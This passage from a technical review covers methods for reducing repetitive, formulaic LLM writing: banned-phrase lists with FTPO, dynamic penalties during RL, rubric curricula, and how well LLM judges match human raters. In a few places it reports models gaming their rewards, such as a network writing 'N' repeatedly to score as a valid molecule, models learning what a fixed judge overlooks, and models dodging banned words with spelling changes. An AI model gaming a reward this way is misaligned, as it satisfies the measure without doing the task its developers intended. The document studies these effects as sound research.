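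In Gemma 3 12B's writing, the name "Elara" was 85,513 times as frequent as in human text, and "heart hammered ribs" was 1,192 times as frequent. These ratios are so large partly because both are rare in human writing, so they don't show how often a reader would see either one. Most models share many habits. For example, "flickered" was among the 120 most overused words for 66 of the 67 models that Paech and colleagues compared. But lists were more similar within model families than between them, so they build a separate list for each model.

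They then use the list to make training data.

1. The most overused patterns go on a ban list. The list of 2,000 for Gemma has 1,000 words, 500 pairs and 500 trigrams.
2. The model writes again while a program watches for these patterns. When one appears, the program returns to the pattern's first token, multiplies that token's probability by $10^{-10s}$ and draws again. The setting $s$ runs from 0, which allows the pattern, to 1, which practically forbids it.
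3. Each such return supplies a training example, made up of the text so far, the rejected token and several plausible alternatives.

Values of $s$ between 0 and 1 allow a pattern when no alternative is suitable. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and "Tapestry" has a probability of 0.99 as the next word. With $s$ = 0.2, this falls to 0.0099, but the next best word, "Mural", has a probability of only 0.0005. The program excludes any word less than a tenth as probable as the best one, so it still chooses "Tapestry".

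This flexibility also helps with checks that require repetition. Paech and colleagues asked for 500-word stories that used a banned phrase exactly three times. With $s$ = 0.4, the program suppressed 90% of banned patterns in ordinary writing but fully allowed them in these stories. However, returning and redrawing cut the rate of text generation by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96% with 8,000.

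### Training the model to choose other words

To avoid that delay, Paech and colleagues train the preference into the model with a method called Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO). In their example, the story so far is "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected next token is "Elara", and the alternatives are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

FTPO works on logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. If $y[r]$ is the logit of the rejected token and $y[c]$ that of an alternative, then $\Delta_c = y[c] - y[r]$ is the alternative's lead. The main part of the loss, which training tries to reduce, is

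$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \frac{\sum_{c} w_c \log\left(1 + e^{m-\Delta_c}\right)}{\sum_{c} w_c}, \qquad w_c = \min\left(1, \max\left(0, \frac{m-\Delta_c}{m}\right)\right).$$

The loss is large while "Elara" is more probable than the alternatives. An alternative stops contributing to the loss once its log-probability exceeds that of "Elara" by the margin $m$. With the default margin of 2, the alternative must be $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as "Elara".

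Two further terms keep the model near its starting point. One penalises squared changes in the logits of "Elara" and the alternatives, but only beyond a set tolerance. The other penalises any change in the logits of all other tokens. Both terms work similarly to a KL penalty, but Paech and colleagues avoid KL because it compares probabilities. Lowering the probability of "Elara" must raise others, so a KL term would also affect unrelated words.

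These restraints are needed to preserve quality. In a test on Gemma, setting the margin so high that the cut-off rarely applied suppressed 98% of banned patterns, but the quality score fell from 67.8 to 19.6 and the model began repeating single words. Removing the penalty on the logits of "Elara" and the alternatives lowered the quality score to 39.7.

In their main results, Paech and colleagues compare models trained with FTPO and DPO on the same examples. Lexical diversity measures how varied the vocabulary is, with each original model's score set to 100.

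| Model and size of ban list | Banned patterns suppressed (%) | Writing quality | Long stories | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, original | 0 | 67.8 | 51.3 | 88.8 | 59.0 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 | 92.4 | 68.9 | 47.5 | 87.6 | 55.9 | 101.1 |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 83.4 | 67.5 | 52.3 | 88.9 | 59.2 | 95.1 |
| DPO, 2,000 | 82.0 | 63.0 | 36.6 | 84.7 | 54.1 | 91.0 |
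| DPO, 8,000 | 81.4 | 54.6 | 26.9 | 86.4 | 57.1 | 73.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.2, original | 0 | 72.9 | 56.0 | 90.0 | 81.2 | 100 |
| FTPO, 1,000 | 89.5 | 74.6 | 58.4 | 89.5 | 81.1 | 102.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, original | 0 | 64.3 | 36.8 | 92.9 | 80.1 | 100 |
| FTPO, 1,000 | 66.4 | 63.2 | 35.6 | 92.3 | 79.9 | 99.7 |

FTPO suppressed more banned patterns than DPO on Gemma and damaged the model far less. With 2,000 banned patterns, Gemma still lost 3.8 points on long stories and 3.1 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Llama was more prone to damage, so Paech and colleagues trained only its output layer, which probably explains why suppression was weaker on that model.

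LLMs assigned both writing scores. GPT-5 rated the shorter pieces mainly on grammar, formatting, coherence and repetition, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated the long stories. Removing around nine tenths of the overused patterns hardly changed GPT-5's ratings, which suggests that FTPO did not harm the writing but gives little reason to think the writing improved. Paech and colleagues recommend repeating the quality evaluations with human raters.

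The experiments apply FTPO to finished models, outside reinforcement learning on a rule-based reward. A developer could run it after IF-RLVR, but the benchmarks in the table don't show how much of the gain in checker scores would remain. The ban list would also need to suit the kind of writing the model produces, because a list built from fiction would miss the stock phrases in business letters.

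### Penalties that change during training

Baldo and colleagues designed Dynalize, which adds penalties during reinforcement learning as the model picks up habits. A ban list made before or after reinforcement learning can't respond to these habits as they appear. In Dynalize, each output starts with its score from the preference reward model. A language model judge then checks the output against the current list of penalties, and the output loses 0.5 for each listed behaviour the judge finds.

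Every five steps, a larger language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent responses to 16 prompts. It is shown which ones scored above their group's average and looks for bad habits among them. It can propose a penalty only if the habit appears in responses to at least two prompts. After a check for duplicates, at most one new penalty is added to the list. A penalty is removed when none of the sampled responses triggers it.

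For creative writing, the list grew to 15 penalties over 200 steps. Most describe habits that no count of word sequences could detect.

| Penalty | Step added | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Circular pseudo-profound dialogue | 10 | Dramatic lines that contradict or merely restate one another |
| Sentimental epilogue over-extension | 50 | Paragraphs of reflection after the story has ended |
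| Echoed prompt-line as refrain | 90 | A phrase from the prompt repeated word for word through the story |
| Antagonist or skeptic immediate conversion | 95 | An opponent won over within one scene by a short speech |
| Climactic twist reveals hidden heroism | 135 | A guilty act that turns out to have secretly saved lives |

The refrain penalty would conflict directly with a prompt that asks for a repeated phrase, since its description makes no exception for requested repetition.

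Dynalize partly solves the problem of repetition across outputs. GLM 5.2 can detect that many replies begin with "Okay", but the judge is given only one reply at a time, so the penalty has to apply to every reply that opens this way. In the counselling run, "Okay" openings spread just as they had without penalties until the list included a penalty that explicitly covered them.

Under GRPO, the timing of a penalty for a word matters because it can change the model's behaviour only while some outputs to a prompt still lack the word. If all 16 outputs contain "galactic", the penalty lowers their rewards equally and disappears when the algorithm subtracts the group's mean.

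The table compares training with and without penalties. EQ-Bench scores creative writing out of 100, and MindEval scores simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6.

| | EQ-Bench: best | EQ-Bench: step 200 | MindEval: best | MindEval: step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reward only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 3.92 | 3.80 |

Without penalties, the reward model's scores kept rising while both benchmark scores fell from their peaks. Dynalize reached higher peaks and fell less afterwards. GLM 5.2 also judged both benchmarks, which may favour a model trained to avoid the faults that GLM 5.2 had listed. For counselling, Baldo and colleagues repeated the ratings with two other judges and found gaps at least as large, but they report no such check for creative writing.

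Dynalize corrects a preference reward model and may not do as well with a rule-based reward. If the reward were the share of constraints met, which never exceeds 1, two penalties of 0.5 would reduce a perfect checker score to zero. The penalties would need a much smaller weight or a gate that preserves the reward for passing.

### Less repetition without a penalty

Repetition can also fall when the reward doesn't measure it directly. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short stories, using a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. In ordinary rubric training, the judge gives each story one score based on a full list of criteria. In their method, the judge compares stories in pairs on one criterion at a time, starting with whether the story follows the prompt. The method adds a criterion every 100 steps, and the newest one always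 carries half the weight.

| Qwen3-4B | N-gram repetition score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 11.51 |
| Ordinary rubric rewards | 13.58 |
| Rubric curriculum | 7.52 |

Ordinary rubric rewards increased repetition by 18%, while the curriculum reduced it by 35%. Motwani and colleagues argue that a fixed rubric gives the model time to learn what the judge overlooks, and that changing the criteria interrupts this. They separately trained models on a single criterion each. Scores on that criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined.

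The researchers credit the lower repetition to both the curriculum and the pairwise comparisons, but they report no repetition scores for either one alone and no error estimates for the three figures. Because the reward is learned, the result is at most weak evidence about IF-RLVR, where a developer could vary the constraints during training but the checker would still ignore answer quality.

### Does the formula disappear or move?

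A model that can no longer use a listed phrase may simply adopt another one. The suppression rates in *Antislop* don't measure this, because they cover only the patterns on the ban list. Paech and colleagues cite earlier work on machine translation in which models got round banned words with small spelling changes or related word forms. They also expect new habits to appear. Their software can repeat the search for overused phrases and, according to a note in its settings, extra rounds catch those that emerge after the first ban. However, the settings they print for the list of 2,000 add no new patterns in later rounds.

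Lexical diversity stayed between 95 and 101 after FTPO. It should have risen if Gemma had replaced its overused phrases with many different ones. This is only weak evidence that Gemma didn't, because the banned patterns may make up too little of the text to affect the measure much.

Paech and colleagues drew up new lists of overused phrases for many models and several human authors, then grouped the lists by similarity. Gemma after FTPO came closer to the human authors than any other model did. This is some evidence that the training didn't simply replace old overused phrases with new ones. It doesn't prove that Gemma's writing became less formulaic, because a model with new and unusual habits would also look less like other models.

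In Baldo and colleagues' lists, habits return in slightly different forms. At steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177 of the counselling run, GLM 5.2 proposed penalties for explaining the science behind a symptom or technique when the patient hadn't asked. Each passed the check for duplicates. Either the model kept finding versions that the existing penalties missed, or the check was too lenient, in which case a single explanation could trigger several penalties at once.

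Still, the new habits did not cancel the benefit. One part of MindEval, which does not use the list of penalties, rates whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases and templates. Late in training, the model trained with Dynalize averaged 3.66 on this part, compared with 2.52 for the model trained on the preference reward alone, which had scored 3.29 at its overall best.

Baldo and colleagues also tried correcting the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs to its training data, each with a preferred reply that triggered no penalties and a rejected reply that triggered at least one. A new counselling model trained on the corrected scores showed the same rise and fall in quality. When they added Dynalize to this setup, most of the habits it found were new. Many of the original penalties had been for replies that were too long, while the new list included one for closing a conversation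 with a bare "Night."

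## Studies in which people judged the output

Language models supplied nearly all the quality ratings in these experiments. Fewer studies used human raters, and two of the most useful predate large language models and used small networks.

### Melodies trained on rules of composition

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Sequence Tutor*, trained a small network to write melodies. It first learned to predict the next note in 30,000 songs, but its melodies were usually dull, and 63.3% of their notes were in runs that repeated one note too often. Jaques and colleagues then wrote a reward based on a textbook of melodic composition. A program gave points for staying in key, starting on the tonic (the key's home note), playing short motifs and several other features of good melodies, and deducted 100 points each time a note repeated excessively.

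They added a KL penalty to preserve what the network had learned from real songs. The objective was to maximise

$$L(q) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{q}[r(\tau)]}{c} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p),$$

where $\tau$ is a melody, $r$ its score under the rules, $p$ the pretrained network and $q$ the network in training. Multiplying everything by $c$ gives the objective from the theory section, with $c$ in the place of β. They tried several values and chose 0.5 because they liked those melodies best. That number can't guide anyone training a language model, because these rewards run to −100 and a pass/fail reward never exceeds 1.

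Jaques and colleagues compared three training algorithms. Two, Ψ and G, penalise the full divergence from the pretrained network. The third, Q, is simpler and only adds that network's log-probability for each note to the reward, omitting the part of the penalty that keeps the choices varied. The table shows how well 100,000 melodies from each network followed some of the rules.

| Percentage of notes, leaps or melodies | Pretrained | Q | Ψ | G |
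|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in excessively repeated runs | 63.3 | 0.0 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Notes outside the key | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 28.7 |
| Melodies that start on the tonic | 0.9 | 28.8 | 28.7 | 0.0 |
| Large leaps resolved | 77.2 | 91.1 | 90.0 | 52.2 |
| Melodies with a single highest note | 64.7 | 56.4 | 59.4 | 37.1 |
| Notes that belong to a motif | 5.9 | 75.7 | 73.8 | 69.3 |

The networks almost perfectly learned the rule that carried a 100-point penalty. Having a single highest or lowest note added only 3 points, given at the end of the melody, and the share of melodies with a single highest note fell. Training also halved a reward for every note of delay, so a note played ten steps before the end was credited with about a thousandth of those points.

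Jaques and colleagues also trained a network on the rules alone. The pretrained network gave that network's notes an average log-probability of −3.65, or a probability of about 0.026. A network choosing at random among the 38 possible actions would score about the same. All three networks with an anchor scored higher, so they kept at least some of what they had learned from the songs.

Jaques and colleagues recruited listeners through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In each of 192 ratings, a listener heard two randomly chosen melodies and judged which was better and by how much. A Kruskal-Wallis test, which checks whether several groups of ratings could plausibly come from the same distribution, found a clear difference between the networks (χ²(3) = 109.48, p < 0.001). In Mann-Whitney tests, which compare two groups at a time, all three rule-trained networks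 were rated higher than the pretrained one (p < 0.001). Q and Ψ were also rated higher than G, but did not differ significantly from each other.

These tests assume independent ratings, but a listener who preferred one melody automatically marked down the other. The p-values are therefore probably too small, though a difference this large would likely remain significant under a better test. A bigger problem is that nobody rated melodies from the network trained on the rules alone, so the ratings show that rules with an anchor produced better melodies than no rules, but not whether the anchor contributed to the listeners' enjoyment.

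Following the rules was also more likely to improve the output in this task than in IF-RLVR. The pretrained network's worst fault was repetition, which the rules penalised, so following them usually made a melody more pleasant. Requiring an essay to use the word "war" eight times does not improve it in a comparable way.

The results for G show that the rules only loosely matched what people heard. Over a quarter of its notes were outside the key, but listeners preferred its melodies to the pretrained network's. Jaques and colleagues describe G's melodies as energetic and chaotic, with sequences of repeated notes. The program counted almost no excessive repetition, presumably because the sequences were too short to count under the rule.

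In a second experiment, Jaques and colleagues rewarded a network for writing the formulas of valid, drug-like molecules. They added penalties after it exploited the first version of the reward by writing "N" repeatedly or producing long chains of carbon. Even with the penalties and the anchor, the final network tended to write simple molecules full of carbon, and its average score for drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417. Jaques and colleagues explain that simple formulas are more likely to be valid and that the pretrained network already gave carbon a high probability. The limericks' stock opening persisted under a KL penalty for the same reason.

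### Summaries trained on word overlap

Researchers who worked on automatic summaries met a version of templated drift at about the same time. Their usual checker was ROUGE, a program that counts the words and word sequences a summary shares with one written by a person. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2018), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, used ROUGE as a training reward. They warned that a system can raise its ROUGE score without becoming any more readable or relevant, and they proposed a mixture of two losses:

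$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma L_{\text{rl}} + (1-\gamma)L_{\text{ml}}.$$

The first loss comes from the ROUGE reward, and the second is the ordinary loss for predicting the next word of a human-written summary. Paulus and colleagues reasoned that a language model's probabilities capture readability better than word overlap does. CALIF relies on a similar idea. Unlike a KL penalty, which keeps the system close to its own earlier way of writing, the second loss pulls it toward human summaries.

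*A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) describes a study in which five evaluators scored each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and relevance. The system trained on the mixed loss had the highest average on both, 7.04 for readability and 7.45 for relevance. The study's best ROUGE-1 score, which counts single words, was 41.16 on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, higher than any previous system's.

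Readers therefore preferred the mixture to training on ROUGE alone. The ranking doesn't show how much of the lost readability the mixture restored. But it answers the question that the melody study left open, because people also rated the system trained only on the programmatic reward.

The mixture soon became common practice. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) used it in every reinforcement learning experiment to keep the summaries readable. People rated the final system's summaries higher for relevance and readability than those of an older system. The older system used no reinforcement learning, so this comparison tests the whole system and gives little evidence about the mixed loss. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization* (2019) warned that training on ROUGE alone can cause too much repetition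 and make the text less fluent.

### What experts thought of RLMR

The main recent study of this kind tested RLMR, which sets the penalty for breaking a constraint separately for each group of outputs. Liao and colleagues drew 200 random prompts from WriteEval, their own set of 890 Chinese writing tasks, and had people score the answers on three scales.

| Scale | Range | What it covers | Satisfactory score |
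|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 1–4 | Meeting the user's intent, format and other requirements | 4 |
| Content quality | 1–5 | Accuracy, logic, depth and relevance | 3 or more |
| Overall performance | 1–5 | Usefulness, and how much editing the answer needs | 3 or more |

On the overall scale, an answer scores 2 if 70% of its text needs changes, 3 if up to 30% does, and 4 if up to 10% does. RLMR had the largest share of satisfactory answers on all three scales. In pairwise comparisons of overall performance, raters preferred RLMR to the model trained on the writing reward alone for 45.5% of prompts and to linear weighting for 33.5%. The remaining comparisons were ties or losses.

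The abstract gives a different figure, a 72.75% win rate in pairwise comparisons by experts. That would be 145.5 wins on 200 prompts, so it can't be a simple count of wins. It equals the result against the writing-only model if a tie counts as half a win and RLMR had 91 wins, 109 ties and no losses. Liao and colleagues don't explain how they calculated it, and the two lower figures are safer to quote.

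Neither the preprint nor the version that Liao and colleagues published at AAAI gives the number of expert raters, their background or how often they agreed, and neither reports a statistical test. Two editors can easily disagree about whether a letter needs changes to 10% or 30% of its text, and a difference between models means less when raters differ widely on the same answer.

The evidence is also limited because raters did not compare RLMR in pairs with the original model or with the model trained on verification alone, which is the closest of these models to one trained on a rule-based reward. The comparisons they did make suggest that adding a constraint check to a writing reward makes answers more useful, and that RLMR's changing penalty works better than a plain average. They don't test whether a writing reward repairs the damage from training on constraints alone. Overall performance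 includes following instructions, so some of RLMR's lead over the writing-only model must come from obeying word limits and formats rather than from better prose.

The scales barely account for formulaic writing. Originality appears only in the description of a 5 for content quality, so an accurate, well-organised but thoroughly predictable essay could still get a 4. But raters can mark down formulaic writing when it is bad enough. Of the doctor's two replies to the patient, Liao and colleagues give the warm one 3 points and the formulaic one 2, although only the formulaic one met the constraints.

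### People's ratings of varied stories

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos asked people about variety directly. For each of 30 prompts, three evaluators read a set of five stories from one model and gave the whole set separate scores from 1 to 5 for quality and diversity. They compared the model trained to vary genre, style, tone and names with DDPO, which builds diversity into preference training, and DQO, which optimises quality together with embedding distance.

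| Llama 3.1 8B | Quality, rated by people | Diversity, rated by people | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQO | 4.01 | 2.82 | 0.135 |
| DDPO | 1.79 | 2.95 | 0.236 |
| Reward for varied genre, style, tone and names | 4.02 | 3.87 | 0.226 |

DDPO ranks first by embedding distance, but people rated its stories almost a full point less diverse than those of the top-rated model. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suggest that readers hesitate to call a set of stories diverse when the stories are bad, however different they are. Their own automated diversity score ranked the three models in the same order as people did, but the top model's lead over DDPO was only 10.5% on that score, compared with 31% in people's ratings.

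This is encouraging evidence for a diversity bonus that requires a minimum level of quality. The main gap, again, is that nobody rated the original model. DQO can roughly stand in for it on variety, because their automated diversity scores were 0.380 and 0.378. If readers would also have found those two about equally varied, the bonus raised diversity by about one point out of five. DQO is a poor substitute for judging quality, since it finished 98% of its stories and the original model only 73%. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos report no significance test, but a one-point gap across 90 ratings per model is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

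For phrase suppression, Paech and colleagues report only LLM-judged quality. This is an awkward gap because the method responds to a complaint from human readers, who get tired of phrases like "voice barely above a whisper". Paech and colleagues add that standard quality metrics rarely penalise sentences of the form "not x, but y". If the LLM judges don't penalise them either, their scores can't show the benefit of removing them.

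### How well language models stand in for people

Many results come from LLM judges, and whether those results can be trusted depends on what the judge has to decide. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos compared their judge's labels with human labels on 100 stories.

| | Two people agree (%) | Judge agrees with people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the prompt | 92.3 | 90.4 |
| Has a proper ending | 100.0 | 94.1 |
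| Genre | 80.6 | 82.7 |
| Tone | 84.6 | 81.7 |
| Style | 89.3 | 91.7 |
| Average, with coherence and remarks to the user | 91.6 | 89.9 |

These figures are less impressive than they look, for two reasons. First, most stories pass the yes-or-no tests, which makes agreement easy. Two raters who each passed 95% of stories at random would still agree 90.5% of the time. Second, the judge's labels were compared with the combined verdict of several people, which reduces the effect of individual mistakes, whereas the first column compares one person with another. The results for genre are more impressive because there were nine genres to choose from, so guessing would rarely produce a match.

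None of these labels measures story quality, on which agreement is much lower. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) collected preferences from professional screenwriters, who chose the better of two continuations of the same story. They then trained a language model to write an analysis of both continuations and predict the choice. On 500 new pairs, the trained judge agreed with the screenwriters 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

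A judge without this training probably does worse. To make training examples, Li, Lei and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the screenwriters' pairs in both orders and kept only those where it made the same choice both times and agreed with the screenwriter. They kept about 1,400 of more than 4,000 pairs, or at most 35%. Random guessing would meet both conditions for 25% of pairs if the judge guessed again after the order changed, and for 50% if it kept its first guess. So Gemini often changed its choice when the order changed, often disagreed with the screenwriters, or both.

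The 68% should be compared with how often two screenwriters agree with each other. The judge is about as good as another screenwriter if that figure is 70% of pairs, but misses a great deal if it is 90%. Li, Lei and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who rated creative writing showed low agreement, so the highest agreement a judge could reach is probably well below 100%.

A judge with this accuracy can still be useful for comparing two training methods, because random mistakes tend to shrink a difference between them without reversing it. Suppose readers prefer method A's answer in 70% of pairs, and a judge matches them 68% of the time whichever answer they prefer. The judge will then choose A in

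$$0.70 \times 0.68 + 0.30 \times 0.32 = 0.57$$

of pairs. The lead is smaller but points the right way, and enough pairs would reveal it. Mistakes that follow a pattern are more dangerous. A judge that likes long answers will favour whichever method writes longer ones, and extra pairs only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

By the same arithmetic, a judge making random mistakes at this rate would choose CALIF's answer in at most 68% of side-by-side comparisons, even if readers preferred it every time. GPT-5.6 Sol chose CALIF's answer over the rule-based one in 83% of the pairs it didn't call a tie. Either it judges these pairs more accurately than a story judge judges stories, or it favors some feature of CALIF's answers that readers may not care about. The first explanation is quite likely for many of the pairs, because telling a real explanation from the single word "config"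 is far easier than choosing between two competent scenes. LLM judges are therefore more believable when drift has made answers empty or broken than when the answers are fluent but stale.

### One output or twenty

Human raters can also miss formulaic output, because most studies show them one output at a time and a template is only visible across several. "Okay" is a good way to begin a reply to a patient, but it becomes irritating when the reader knows that most of the replies begin that way.

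A short calculation gives a sense of the problem. Let a share $f$ of a model's outputs use the same opening, and suppose a reader can notice it only after seeing it at least twice. In a random sample of $k$ outputs, the chance of that is

$$1 - (1-f)^k - k f (1-f)^{k-1}.$$

| Share of outputs with the opening | 1 output | 2 outputs | 5 outputs | 20 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 1% | 8% | 61% |
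| 30% | 0% | 9% | 47% | 99% |
| 60% | 0% | 36% | 91% | nearly 100% |

The last row matches the counselling model's "Okay". Pairwise comparisons don't show that a model repeats its opening, because the two outputs come from different models. Someone who rates hundreds of answers in a row will probably notice the opening eventually. But then an answer's score depends on whether it came early or late in the session, and averaging the scores hides when the rater noticed.

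*Avoidance Decoding for Diverse Multi-Branch Story Generation* (2025) is about how a trained model chooses each next word as it writes, so it doesn't test a training method. Seven people read five stories from each system together and scored the set from 1 to 5, which can reveal similarities that rating each story alone would miss. To score well on diversity, the stories had to differ in more than the names of characters or themes. A separate score measured whether the language was coherent.

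| Way of choosing the next word | Sound language | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Typical sampling | 4.06 | 1.62 |
| Mirostat | 4.18 | 2.43 |
| Top-p | 4.00 | 2.71 |
| Top-k | 3.94 | 3.38 |

The four methods' scores differ by at most 0.24 points on language but by up to 1.76 on diversity. Rating only how well each story was written would have shown little difference between them. The diversity gap may be wider than usual because the raters saw only the last five of fifteen stories, where the differences in variety were most prominent. The exact order of the methods is also uncertain because there were seven raters, and their scores often differed by a point or more.

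People take much longer to rate a set of outputs than a single one. Llama 3.1 8B's stories in the short-story study averaged 481 words, so a rater would have to read about 2,400 words to rate a set of five and nearly 10,000 to rate a set of twenty. A language model can read that much for very little money. In *RISE-RL* (2026), an LLM judge compares two methods by reading six answers from each to the same prompt, in three shuffled orders, with instructions to ignore superficial substitutions. In principle, this judge can detect similarities across answers that ratings of single answers miss. But people and LLM judges may agree about the genre of one story and still disagree about whether six stories feel alike, so a judge of sets needs its own comparison with human readers.

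All three of these set-based studies used answers to one prompt, so, like the diversity bonuses, they can miss repetition across prompts. A reader who saw "eyes never leaving" in five stories about the same dragon might attribute the phrase to the shared subject. The subject could not explain the repetition if the phrase kept appearing in answers to twenty unrelated requests.
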